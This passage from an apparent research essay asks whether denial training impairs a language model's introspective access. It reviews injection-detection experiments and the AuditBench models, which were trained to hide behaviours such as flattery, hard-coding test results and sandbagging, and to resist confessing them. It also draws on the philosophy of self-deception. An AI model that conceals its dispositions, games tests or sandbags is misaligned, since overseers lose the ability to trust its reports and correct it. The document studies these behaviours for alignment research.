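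If the objection is right, however, success on one task is weak evidence of success on others, because a model that can report one conspicuous signal may be unable to report anything less conspicuous. Rubin and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their sentence task, where the trace was so easy to recover that finding it did not require a general ability to inspect internal computation.

Singh and colleagues say better evidence could come from an intervention that separates a model's behaviour from its reports about that behaviour. The swap from Spanish to French comes close because it changed what Claude said about the language but not the language it wrote in, though Claude was describing a passage rather than itself. The equivalent for the gambler would be to change the preference in the J-space and see whether the model describes itself as cautious while still taking risks.

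## Reluctance that hides intact access

According to Premise 4, reluctance changes what a model says without changing its introspective access. A false report is a case of suppression when the model can report accurately but its reluctance prevents it from doing so. The natural way to test for suppression is to remove the reluctance. If the model then reports accurately, its access was intact.

A switch from "no" to "yes" is not enough to pass this test. If developers make the gambler less inclined to deny things and it then calls itself risk-seeking, they still need to compare it with untouched copies given the same treatment. They also need to remove the reluctance without supplying access in some other way. A copy saved before the denial training might well admit the preference, but returning to it would also undo any damage the training had done to the model's access, so its answer would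 not show whether the denying model still had any.

### How a model says no to an injection

Macar and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when it denies an injected thought. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 500 concepts, mostly on Google's Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. At the best settings, the model detected an injection in about 38% of trials and never claimed to detect one when there was none. It detected 55 concepts, including garlic and chocolate, at least 90% of the time, and never detected 63 others, including silk and mirrors. Some denials still showed traces of the concept. When the concept was irony, the model said it detected nothing and added that it felt a bit like a character in a philosophical joke.

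To find the source of the denials, the researchers looked at the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token's vector separately. A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP that breaks the MLP's computation into a very large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text.

Some of these features, which the researchers call gates, make "No" the default answer. The researchers selected the 200 features that most favoured "No" over "Yes". The most important one, in layer 45, normally responds to text leading up to an emphatic "no". It is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger.

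Other features carry evidence of the injection. They are mostly in the layers just after it, and they become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to interjections and informal phrases. There are hundreds of thousands of these features, each with a tiny effect. Together they reduce the gates' activity, and the model stops answering "no" once that activity is low enough.

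Several interventions support this account. When the researchers left the injection in place but reset the 200 gates to their no-injection level, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the lowered gates into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting about 441,000 evidence features reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, and resetting those that feed the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

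The features that most favoured "Yes" made no measurable difference, which counts against the objection that an injection simply pushes the model towards "yes". Another experiment also counts against it. The researchers took two concepts that the model could usually detect and injected the difference between their vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of such pairs. If a single direction in the activations meant "yes", the model could have detected at most one of the two.

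On this account, when the model denies an injection of "silk", it is probably because the evidence was too weak to overcome its default answer. Either stronger evidence or a weaker default could have changed the answer, so attributing the denial to only one of them would be arbitrary.

The researchers also tested whether the model could name the concept without having to decide whether to say yes. In this test, which they call forced identification, they started its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it continue. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time when they held the gates at their no-injection level. These results show that the concept still influences the model's words when the gates are closed. They don't show that the model has registered an injection and is suppressing the report, even though it denies the thought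 and can name it once given the "yes". As Macar and colleagues point out, a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has noticed anything.

### Removing the refusal signal

Chat models have an internal signal that makes them refuse harmful requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that it also makes models deny having thoughts, so they removed it from Gemma3-27B and repeated the experiment with a weaker injection. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

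Removing the refusal signal also improved detection in four other models, although for OLMo-3.1-32B the gain was negligible at that injection strength. Removing a random signal of the same size mostly did not help.

With the refusal signal removed, the signal detection formulas give

$$d' = z(0.638) - z(0.073) = 0.353 + 1.454 = 1.81,$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.353 - 1.454) = 0.55.$$

The corresponding figures for the original model depend on its true false alarm rate. They can't be calculated from a rate of exactly 0%, because $z(0)$ is minus infinity, and a model that makes no false alarms in a limited number of trials may still make some in a larger number. Two plausible rates give quite different results:

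| Gemma3-27B | Detection | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, if the true rate was 0.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| Original, if the true rate was 1% | 10.8% | 1% | 1.09 | 1.78 |
| Refusal signal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

If the true false-alarm rate was about 0.1%, removing the refusal signal made the model much more willing to say yes but left its sensitivity practically unchanged. This is pure suppression, and Premise 4 describes it correctly. If the rate was 1%, the model also became considerably more sensitive. Telling these possibilities apart takes a lot of data, because a model with a true rate of 1% would produce no false alarms in 100 trials more than a third of the time.

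The false alarm rate also depends on the number the researchers give each trial in the prompt. They calculated the 0% rate from trials numbered 1 to 10, but some higher numbers produce false alarms. For example, "Trial 30" reliably makes the model claim to detect a thought about apples.

An increase in sensitivity could have at least two explanations. The refusal signal might have blurred the difference between the two kinds of trial just before the answer, as the last layers of Qwen 32B may do, in which case the model had access all along. Or removing the signal might have changed which evidence the model uses. The researchers found that some evidence features were less closely related to detection after the signal was removed, and they suggest that the altered model may draw on other evidence. The accurate reports would then come partly from access that the original model did not have in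 that form.

Reluctance explains many of the original denials, but not all. The altered model still missed 36% of injections. Even with a criterion of zero, a model with a d′ of 1.81 would miss about 18% and raise false alarms just as often. So the original model was reluctant and also had imperfect evidence, and a single denial could come from both, which a choice between "cannot report" and "will not report" doesn't allow.

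### The default "no" that remains

Removing the refusal signal did not remove the gates. The main gate was still most active without an injection, and the layer 45 MLP was still the most important for detection. The model therefore has at least two separate tendencies to say no, and only one is related to refusing harmful requests.

The model needs the gates to report accurately, so removing them as another layer of reluctance would be a mistake. The base model mostly lacks this gating pattern, and it reports an injection about as often when there is none as when there is one. Suppressing the gates in the trained model also produced false claims. A "yes" is informative when the default answer is "no" and evidence can change it. The default becomes a problem when it is so strong that good evidence can't overcome it.

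This complicates the suppression test for the gambler. If developers removed everything that made it say no, it would probably call itself risk-seeking, but so would a copy that had never been made risk-seeking, if they changed it the same way. They would have to remove only the excess reluctance, and nothing inside the model marks where the excess begins.

### Training the reluctance away

Macar and colleagues also used training to counteract the denials. They fine-tuned five models, each on about 1,000 pairs of answers about topics such as emotions and subjective experience, to favor answers that affirm thoughts and internal states over the usual denials. Detection of injections generally improved, and false alarms stayed near zero. The most consistent version of the training taught the models to say that something in them plays the role of a feeling, without claiming to feel as humans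 do. It improved detection in all five models when the weaker injection was used.

The researchers also tried training that changed only the style of the answers. Training the models to sound emotional produced many false alarms, and training them to sound tentative had no effect. It therefore seems to matter that the models learned to stop denying internal states. The experiment is close to an ideal test of suppression, because the training contained no examples of injections that could have taught the models to recognise one.

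The researchers got the largest improvement by training a single vector and adding it to Gemma's activations in every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on 8,000 examples with the correct answers, covering 400 concepts, and tested it on 100 other concepts. In layer 29, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, with no false alarms.

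The model's answers almost certainly became more sensitive, because greater willingness to report can hardly explain this result. Whatever the starting point, a gain of 74.7 points from willingness alone would require the criterion to fall by at least 2.29 standard deviations. Even if the false alarm rate was as high as 1% afterwards, it would have been at most about two in a million before.

The vector is the same in both kinds of trial, so the information that distinguishes them must come from the rest of the model. The vector changes how that information affects the answer. Macar and colleagues conclude that the model had an ability it normally fails to use. They found that the vector contains a general push towards "yes", which may offset the default "no", and that the main gate matters less when the vector is present.

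But the vector did not make the model better at reporting on itself in general. In one test, the model had to say whether it had written an answer or someone else had inserted it. With the vector, it correctly disowned 16.1% of inserted answers, down from 36.3%, and wrongly disowned 3.1% of its own, down from 5.6%. Sensitivity fell from 1.24 to 0.88, and the criterion rose from 0.97 to 1.43. The model also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer, acknowledging 19.4% of such hints on a set of difficult science questions, down from 44.6%. If a single reluctance had been hiding a general ability to introspect, removing it should have improved these reports too.

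### Models trained not to confess

Injections are current states, whereas *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studies the concealment of dispositions. The researchers built models that have hidden behaviours and resist admitting them. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The 14 behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a tendency to invent citations about AI safety. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, then used two separate methods to train each resulting model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

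To instil a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed it. They then used an automated system to get the models to confess, had another model rewrite the confessions to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they also penalised the original confessions during training, which made it harder to get those models to confess again.

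Before they were trained not to confess, the models often confessed readily when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviours. This is more convincing for the models trained on conversations, which, like the gambler, saw only examples of the behaviour. The models trained on documents confessed more readily, but a model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 can describe PRISM-4 from memory, much as it can describe a historical figure.

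These models therefore meet the requirements for a suppression test, because they were first able to report and later became reluctant to. In the most direct attempt to remove the reluctance, researchers steered the models towards honesty with a vector calculated from honest and dishonest answers, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. An AI investigator that could compare steered and ordinary answers identified the hidden behaviour in 22.3% of its attempts, whereas one that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5%. Steering seems to have lowered the models' threshold for confessing to anything. This doesn't show that the models had lost access, because the vector may have failed to remove the particular reluctance that the training had instilled.

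Taking the models out of the assistant role was more effective. When an auxiliary program had them continue many pieces of ordinary text, the investigator's success rate rose to 58.0%. Having them write the user's side of a conversation also helped. For example, some models praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed them and treated everyone else normally. When these models wrote messages as the user, they tended to invent people who worked at Anthropic, and for two of them the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 and 15 of 16 attempts. The information was clearly still in the models, but inventing a user from Anthropic is not a self-report. A model could do this by reproducing the kind of conversation it was trained on, without any access to how it treats such people.

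### Does an introspection adapter reveal access or create it?

The introspection adapter built by Shenoy and colleagues comes closer to a self-report, because it makes the model describe its own behaviour when asked. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models gave at least some correct descriptions, but often in only a small share of their answers. Two of the behaviours, praising Anthropic researchers and cheating on programming tests by hard-coding the expected results, never came up when the researchers questioned the models without the adapter. With it, the models described one in 22% of their answers and the other in 26%.

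They also tried the adapter on a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Over 100 questions, the model reported two of its 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it, including one it had picked up without direct training. It never mentioned its central aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The adapter had learned to describe one behaviour per model, so this omission does not show that the model lacked access to the aim.

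These results look like successful suppression tests, but the adapter was trained on hundreds of models with correct descriptions of their behaviour. A sceptic could say this training built a new connection between behaviour and report. A model that still acts on a disposition must encode it somewhere, so enough training might make the disposition reportable even if the original access were gone.

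Very little needs to be added to make a model describe its behaviour correctly more often, which is the best reason to think it already had access. In experiments with Qwen3-14B, adding one constant vector to a single layer multiplied the rate of correct descriptions by 2.38, and a rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The vector is the same for every model and behaviour, so it cannot contain the answer. More direct evidence comes from a model trained to attach warnings about hazards and protective gear to its sentences. Even without the adapter, the logit lens showed words related to this habit in the intermediate layers, but they faded before the output. With the adapter, they lasted until the final layer. This pattern is what we would expect from suppression, although Shenoy and colleagues examined only one behaviour this way.

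Other results suggest that the adapter does more than remove trained denials. In models of three sizes that had not been trained to conceal anything, fewer than 10% of descriptions were correct without an adapter. With one, the share reached 37.7% in the smallest model and 77.3% in the largest. General assistant training might have left these models somewhat reluctant to report, but the adapter may also have given them a reporting ability they had lacked in usable form. If so, its success with AuditBench models is not good evidence that those models' access survived the denial training.

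The adapter also worked less well when the original model, from which the researchers made their training copies, already had the behaviour. The rates then fell from 22% and 26% to 8% and 10%. We would expect this if the adapter had partly learned to describe whatever distinguishes a copy from the original. Reports of a behaviour that the copies and the original share are therefore better evidence of a general ability, and the adapter still produced some. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the reports are introspection in the strict sense used by Binder and colleagues.

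A comparison with models that have had no denial training would help show what the adapter does. If the adapter restored confessions only in AuditBench models that had confessed before denial training, it would appear to restore access that already existed. If it improved models that had never confessed just as much, it would more likely be supplying the ability to report.

### False confessions

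The adapter also makes models report behaviours they do not have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported were false and came from the adapter's training set. They also tested models trained to obey harmful requests written in code. For one of these models, the leading guess drawn from its answers was that it played down medical emergencies, a common false report. The correct guess, that it followed instructions without questioning them, came second.

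For one kind of behaviour, they report enough to estimate sensitivity. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a task than one can. With the adapter, two models that did this claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, while AuditBench models that did not sandbag made such claims in 15.8%. This gives

$$d' = z(0.330) - z(0.158) = -0.440 + 1.003 = 0.56.$$

The adapter therefore gives only a little information about whether a model sandbags, and the researchers acknowledge that even this could be due to other differences between the two groups. The adapter's descriptions mostly followed a formula from its training, falsely describing the model as answering a certain type of question wrongly unless the user gave a password.

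The grading was also generous. A model that gives needlessly long answers gets credit for saying that it has "issues with response length". This makes it easier for a model to be right at least once, and the total of 50 models doesn't reflect how many false descriptions came with the correct ones. For the behaviours that rose from 0% to 22% and 26%, we would also need to know how often the adapter makes other models claim the same thing. Praising only Anthropic researchers is an unusual habit to invent, so those reports are probably not just lucky guesses.

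### Denying distress for oneself but not for others

Training can also make a model reluctant to claim something it may not have. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models questionnaires containing statements such as "my emotions get out of control". One group covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions that assistants are not supposed to have. The models rated each statement in a new conversation, once as themselves and once as a typical person, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

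The quarter of models most restrained about themselves endorsed the distress statements at 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as the simulated person. The least restrained quarter answered almost the same way in both roles, at 0.54 and 0.58. The restrained models can therefore make these claims but mostly avoid making them about themselves. Sorting the models by how they describe themselves exaggerates the difference between the groups, but it does not explain why the restrained models' answers change so much with the role.

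In a second study of open models, Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training did not reduce claims of distress and similar states in general, but it reduced them sharply in some models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score for itself fell from 0.47 to 0.08, and the simulated person's score went from slightly below the model's own to 0.37 above it. Larger post-trained models tended to claim less distress (r = −0.42), whereas size made little difference among base models (r = 0.11). The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so it needs confirmation. Post-training can also encourage claims about an inner life. It made 62 of the 67 models more willing to claim warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning.

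Some of the difference between the two roles exists before post-training, since base models endorsed distress 0.09 more for a simulated person than for themselves. The comparison with assistants is imperfect because base models had to choose a number, while assistants answered in their usual chat format and could refuse. But post-training made the difference between the roles much more closely related to how little distress a model claims for itself.

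These results show a reporting policy, meaning a stable pattern in what a model will claim about itself. They do not show that the restrained models have any distress, let alone access to it. A score of 0.47 for a simulated person reflects what the model has learned about people, and a model with no inner states could also produce it. If the model has no distress, its low score for itself is accurate, even if training would have produced the same score in a distressed model. Plisiecki and colleagues likewise warn against treating high scores as evidence of suffering or low scores as evidence of its absence.

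For the same reason, the suppression test cannot show what these models have access to. With injections, the experimenter knows which trials should get a "yes", and with the gambler, developers can count its choices. But if developers removed the restraint from one of Plisiecki's models and the score it gave itself rose from 0.19 to 0.47, they would have no independent measure of distress to check which score was more accurate.

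## What self-deception is in people and what a machine version would require

If Premise 4 is right, being reluctant to admit a fact about yourself doesn't make it harder for you to see. People often seem to be counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an imaginary student, Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology and doesn't need to check her test results. She ignores an email from her teacher headed "your class performance", hurries away when the teacher tries to talk to her, and dreads looking at her grades. She would have no reason to avoid finding out how she was doing if she had no idea. If she were lying, she would only need to hide the results from other people, but she avoids seeing them herself.

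Philosophers disagree about almost every aspect of self-deception, including its definition. At a minimum, a motive or emotion leads someone to adopt and keep a false belief despite evidence against it, and they may act in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) gives the example of a business owner who takes out a loan because she believes things are picking up, despite signs that her business will fail. She has the information she needs, so ignorance doesn't explain her mistake. She also stakes money on what she says, which a mere liar would be unlikely to do.

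### The two paradoxes

When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows that a claim is false and intentionally gets the victim to believe it. The traditional view is that self-deception works the same way, with one person in both roles. This view explains why self-deception differs from an honest mistake and why we blame people for it, but it leads to two paradoxes.

The static paradox concerns the person's state of mind. As the deceiver, Ellen believes she is failing biology, but as the victim, she believes she isn't. It seems impossible to believe both in full awareness.

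The dynamic paradox concerns how Ellen could get into that state. To carry out a plan to deceive herself, she has to know what she is doing. But a trick doesn't normally work on someone who knows about it, so her plan should fail.

There are ways around both. A person can hold two contradictory beliefs without combining them into one contradictory thought. A plan to deceive oneself can also work if there is enough time to forget it. An official could destroy the records of her crimes, write a false diary, and believe the diary a year later. But Ellen doesn't seem to have forgotten anything, and people often deceive themselves too quickly to have forgotten a plan.

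### Davidson's divided mind

Donald Davidson kept both the contradictory beliefs and the intention, but proposed a boundary within the mind. On his account, the unwelcome belief helps to cause the welcome one. Ellen's belief that she is failing gives her a reason to want to believe otherwise, so she looks for reassuring evidence and avoids the rest. The boundary keeps the two beliefs apart, which resolves the static paradox. It also hides the plan from the part of her mind that it is meant to fool, which resolves the dynamic paradox.

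Other philosophers divided the mind more deeply. David Pears proposed that the deceiving part is a separate centre of agency. According to *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, one objection is that this describes one entity deceiving another, which isn't self-deception. It is also hard to say how many such agents a mind contains.

Davidson largely escapes this objection because he needs only a boundary between attitudes. His more serious problem is that the boundary may serve only to solve the paradoxes. Even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional mostly agree that any division in the mind should also help explain ordinary behaviour. Some psychologists have reported that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them, which would help Davidson, but others doubt that these findings apply to self-deception.

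### Mele's account of motivated bias

In *Real self-deception* (1997), Alfred Mele argues that the paradoxes of self-deception come from modeling it on deceiving someone else. He thinks people can deceive themselves without intending to and without ever believing the unwelcome truth.

The encyclopedia's example is Allison, who believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties although the evidence suggests that she does. In its later form, Mele's account gives six conditions that are jointly enough for self-deception:

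1. Allison's belief is false.
2. Her motives bias the way she treats the evidence.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.
5. She consciously believes there is a significant chance that her daughter does have difficulties.
6. She wrongly thinks that she reached her belief by sound, critical reasoning.

A motive can bias Allison's beliefs without any plan on her part, because people demand more evidence for a conclusion when being wrong about it seems worse. If it seems worse to her to wrongly conclude that her daughter has difficulties than to wrongly conclude that she doesn't, she will need much more evidence to accept that her daughter has them. This is like setting a high criterion for reporting something, except that it affects what she believes as well as what she says.

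Critics say Mele's account can't explain cases of deep conflict, in which a person's behaviour seems to make sense only if they know the truth. Amélie Rorty's example is Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who insists she doesn't have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually emotional letters, as if she were about to leave. Mele replies that a suspicion would be enough to explain this. Someone who thinks she may well have cancer has good reason to write a will, even if she believes on balance that she is healthy. This seems right for Androvna, but a suspicion is a kind of partial awareness, so Mele's account also needs something between knowing and not knowing.

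Other philosophers, including Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández, think the self-deceived person is mistaken about their own mind. On their account, Androvna believes that she is ill but believes that she believes she is healthy. The first belief guides her actions, while the second guides what she says. Critics object that if she doesn't believe she is healthy, she hasn't been deceived about her health. But a false belief about one's own mind is what matters for self-reports, so this account is probably the easiest to apply to the gambler.

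### Can people recognise their own voice without knowing it?

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, tried to show experimentally that people can hold two contradictory beliefs. They proposed four criteria for self-deception: a person must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one, and have a motive for being unaware of it.

Researchers played recordings of voices to participants and asked them whether each voice was their own. They also measured how well the participants' skin conducted electricity, which increases with sweating, as a second sign of recognition. In the first experiment, with 60 undergraduates, some participants misidentified voices even though their skin response suggested that they had recognized them correctly. These participants seemed unaware of their mistakes, and correlations suggested that the mistakes were motivated. In the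 second experiment, also with 60 undergraduates, the researchers first gave each participant an experience of success or failure. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voices, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's.

Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, found almost the same mismatch between answers and skin responses when the voice people had to recognise wasn't their own. A wish to avoid facing oneself could hardly explain that result. They also argued that the evidence about motives had other plausible explanations.

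Success and failure may have changed only how readily people said "that's me". Suppose participants have a sensitivity of $d' = 2$ for their own voice. With a criterion of zero, they miss their own voice 16% of the time and mistake another voice for it equally often. If failure raises the criterion to 0.5, they miss their own voice 31% of the time and claim another voice only 7% of the time. If success lowers it to −0.5, the two figures swap. If the mistakes about other people's voices consisted of claiming them, these shifts would produce the pattern in the second experiment without any hidden belief.

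The skin response also shares a probe's weakness. It shows that something in the body distinguished the voices, but not that the person believed anything about whose voice it was. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self deception* describes a newer experiment that leaves a similar doubt. When participants were uncertain how well they had performed, their skin responses fell between those for telling the truth and those for deceiving. The researchers take this as a trace of unconscious deception, but uncertainty alone might make people sweat a little more.

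In *Flavors of self-deception* (1997), Sackeim and Gur argued that an account of self-deception needs a contradictory belief and a motive for being unaware of it. Neil Levy's *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* offers better evidence for contradictory beliefs than the voice experiments. People with anosognosia apparently believe that nothing is wrong with them but behave as if they were somehow aware of their illness. But brain damage often causes the condition, so it is less clear that these patients have a motive for their denial.

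### The evolutionary account

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers (2011) develop Trivers's idea that natural selection would favour self-deception because it helps people deceive others. Liars may give themselves away through their voice or behaviour, and keeping a lie going takes mental effort. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that people who believe their own falsehoods avoid both problems and may also face less punishment if someone finds them out. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, they point to divisions in the mind that psychologists already describe, such as that between conscious and unconscious memories.

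The theory has some support from a study of university tutorials by Shakti Lamba and Vivek Nityananda, in which students who overestimated their own grades also tended to get inflated ratings from their peers. But the theory doesn't easily explain why people would keep any trace of the truth. Funkhouser objects that an unconscious belief in the truth could produce telltale signs, so a person who wants to fool others would do better to lose the true belief completely. The theory would then explain delusion but not Ellen's avoidance of her grades. People are also poor at spotting lies, so it is less obvious that liars needed self-deception to avoid being caught.

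The theory still matters for the gambler because it describes how denial could come to affect self-knowledge without anyone planning it. Selection only needs to favour individuals whose denials work, and training could do something similar to a model.

### What false denials do to memory

On the evolutionary account, someone who denies a fact might eventually lose track of it. Otgaar, Romeo and colleagues (2017), in *Forgetting having denied*, tested this with a video of an electrician stealing things from a house. All participants first answered questions about the video honestly. They then answered a second set, and half of them had to deny everything. When asked what vehicle the electrician had arrived in, for example, they had to say that he hadn't arrived in one, although the video showed a van.

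The next day, some participants received a list of details and said whether they had talked about each one in the interviews and whether they had seen it in the video. Others wrote down everything they could remember of the interviews and then of the video.

In the first experiment, with 87 participants, those who had answered honestly recognised 91% of the real details they had talked about, and those who had denied them recognised 78%. In the second, with 100 participants, the figures were 94% and 77%. The denials had no detectable effect on memory of the video in either experiment, but people who had denied details were more likely to forget having talked about them.

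The wording of the question might explain some of this. A person who had said Eric came without a vehicle could reasonably answer no when asked whether they had talked about his vehicle. But in the second experiment, when the researchers told participants which details they had left out, those who had given denials were more likely to say they still couldn't remember talking about those details.

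The time allowed for recall also seems to matter. With unlimited time to write, people who had given denials recalled about as many of the real details from the interviews as the others did. With a limit of seven and a half minutes, those who had given denials recalled an average of 8.2 details, compared with 10.4 for the others. Otgaar and colleagues suggest that the extra time had hidden the effect. If so, denial may sometimes make a memory slower to retrieve without erasing it.

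The researchers consider several explanations. Denying something takes mental effort, which leaves less for remembering the conversation. People may also rehearse the details less when they deny them, or the denial may inhibit the memory of talking about them. The experiments did not test which explanation is right.

*Can false denials turn fact into fiction?* reports that false denials impaired memory of the event itself in some studies. But the more consistent finding is that people forget the interview, so this research gives only limited support to the idea that denying a fact damages one's access to it.

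### A definition that needs no feelings or intentions

To apply this to a language model, we need a definition that doesn't assume the model has beliefs, desires or anxieties. Each part of the minimal definition of self-deception has a rough equivalent that researchers can check in principle. The model's behaviour can replace awareness of the truth, its self-reports can replace the false belief, and a history of reward can replace the motive. The effect on self-knowledge becomes a reduction in introspective access.

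A model is then functionally self-deceived about a disposition if it meets four conditions:

1. The disposition persists in its behaviour.
2. Its self-reports deny the disposition.
3. It denies the disposition because training rewarded denial.
4. Its access to the disposition is lower as a result of that training.

"Rewarded" here means that training favored the denial, either by scoring it higher or by providing examples of it to imitate. The first condition is necessary because training could also remove the disposition, which would make the denial true. The third excludes denials that have an unrelated cause. The fourth distinguishes this case from suppression.

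The fourth condition needs a comparison, because any extra training might disturb a model's access. Suppose developers make two copies of the gambler. They train one to deny its preference and give the other the same amount of training on something unrelated. If $B$ is how often a copy takes the risky option and $a$ is its access to the preference, functional self-deception requires

$$B_{\text{denial}} \approx B_{\text{control}} > B_{\text{untouched}}, \qquad a_{\text{denial}} < a_{\text{control}},$$

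where the untouched copy has never had any training on gambles. Access doesn't have to fall to zero, so functional self-deception can come in degrees. Whether denial training ever has this effect is a question for experiments.

Each account of human self-deception would add a different requirement to this definition. Davidson's would require that the gambler represent its preference and that this representation help cause the denial. A gambler that answers "no" only because training made that its standard answer would not qualify. Researchers could test whether the denial depends on the truth, for example by removing the model's representation of its preference and checking whether the denial weakens. They would also have to find a boundary that separates this representation from the model's description of itself.

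Mele's account would require the gambler to mishandle evidence. If researchers showed it a record of its own choices, it would have to explain the record away, although it would call another model with the same record risk-seeking. It would also have to treat its denial as well reasoned while giving some weight to the possibility that the denial is wrong. Without this bias, it might just be repeating a phrase.

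For Funkhouser and Fernández, the gambler would need to represent itself falsely as cautious, and this representation would have to shape more than one answer. For example, the gambler might predict that it would choose cautiously in games it had never seen. The evolutionary account would also require training to have caused the loss of access by favouring gamblers whose reduced access made their denials more convincing. This could happen if developers rewarded a denial only when a lie detector failed to flag it.

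### Three gamblers

Three invented cases show what the definition includes. In each, the model takes the risky option almost every time and says that it isn't risk-seeking.

| Gambler | Denies because training rewarded denial | Access lower as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | yes | no |
| Never had access | possibly | no |
| Learned a false description | depends on the training | depends on what the description replaced |

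The liar learned to deny its preference because developers rewarded the denials. When they remove its reluctance, it describes the preference as accurately as the control copy does, so it isn't self-deceived, however convincing its denials are.

The second gambler never had access to its preference, perhaps because it stores the preference in layers too late to affect its answers about itself. It answers no because assistants usually do. If developers later rewarded it for that answer, it would meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, because training can't reduce access that was never there. An observer who saw only this model's final answers could easily mistake it for a self-deceived one.

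The third gambler has learned that it is a cautious model, and it says so whenever someone asks. Whether it meets the third condition depends on how it learned this. If developers trained it on documents that describe it as cautious, they never rewarded it for denying anything, so it fails the condition. It is more like a person who believes a false biography of themselves. If developers rewarded it for describing itself as cautious, it meets the third condition, and whether it counts as self-deceived depends on the fourth.

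The description might influence the gambler's answer more strongly than the preference does. If so, the gambler still has access to its preference, and the accurate report returns when researchers weaken the description. Alternatively, learning the description might have altered the connection through which the preference used to cause the report. Weakening the description would then leave the gambler guessing. The gambler is functionally self-deceived only in this second case.

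By contrast, the account of self-deception as a false belief about one's own mind might count the third gambler as self-deceived in every version, provided that some motive lay behind the false description. The functional definition is meant to identify models whose self-knowledge the denial has harmed, so it is stricter about access. If a model describes itself falsely but can still report accurately, it has a different problem that needs a different remedy.

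### Whose motive is it?

When a model denies a disposition because its developers wanted it to, the motive seems to be theirs. In its discussion of groups that deceive themselves, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a person is self-deceived only if their own motives distort how they form the belief. If social support is the main cause of a false belief, other people have unwittingly deceived the person. By this standard, a model that gambles but learned from its developers to deny it is a victim of deception or an instrument for deceiving users, rather than self-deceived.

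The developers may not want to deceive anyone, either. They might reward a model for denying that it gets angry because they think the denial is true, or because the people who rate its answers prefer that response. The denial could therefore be false even if nobody intended it to be.

A defender of the term could reply that people's motives also come from outside. A child whose parents punish him for admitting fear may grow up unable to recognise when he is afraid. His parents were the first to want him to deny his fear, but by adulthood the shame is his own, and it affects how he interprets his racing heart. We would probably call him self-deceived.

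The difference is that the man's shame now affects him without his parents' involvement. It applies to situations they never considered, and he finds new ways to avoid noticing his fear. So we should ask whether anything like this motive operates in the model itself after training. If the gambler only repeats its "no" when someone asks about risk, the motive remains with the developers. If it also avoids requests to review its past choices, disputes the records and changes its excuses when the evidence changes, something in the model is protecting the denial. That would be a motive in a functional sense, even if the gambler felt no shame.

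Another answer is to treat the developers and the model as one system. Trivers argued that NASA deceived itself about the space shuttle Challenger. It had strong incentives to see the risks as small, and it kept the evidence of danger in parts of the organisation that its decision-makers didn't listen to. A company that trains its model to deny a fault and then relies on the model's denials could deceive itself in a similar way. In that case, the self-deception would belong to the company, and the model would only be the part that gives the reassuring answer.

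Denial can damage access even when it serves someone else's motive. The participants in the memory experiments denied Eric's van only because the researchers told them to, yet they still became worse at remembering that they had talked about the van.

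## Whether training a model to deny something damages its access to it

Premise 4 is that reluctance to report something leaves access to it unchanged. Research on people gives only weak grounds for doubting this, because people who deny an event on instruction mostly keep their memory of it. The premise is more doubtful for language models, because denial training changes the same weights that access depends on.

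### Four possible effects

Denial training could have at least four effects on the gambler:

- Output block: the preference still reaches the layers that produce the answer, but a learned push towards "no" overrides it there.
- False description: the gambler learns that it is cautious, and this description outweighs the preference when someone asks.
- Broken route: the preference stays in the model and drives its choices, but no longer influences what the model says about itself.
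- Erasure: the training deletes the representation of the preference that the reports drew on.

A model trained to deny that it gambles could lose the representation its reports relied on and still gamble because of another one. Similarly, Claude seemed to represent the language of a passage in more than one way, and it needed different representations to name the language and to continue the text.

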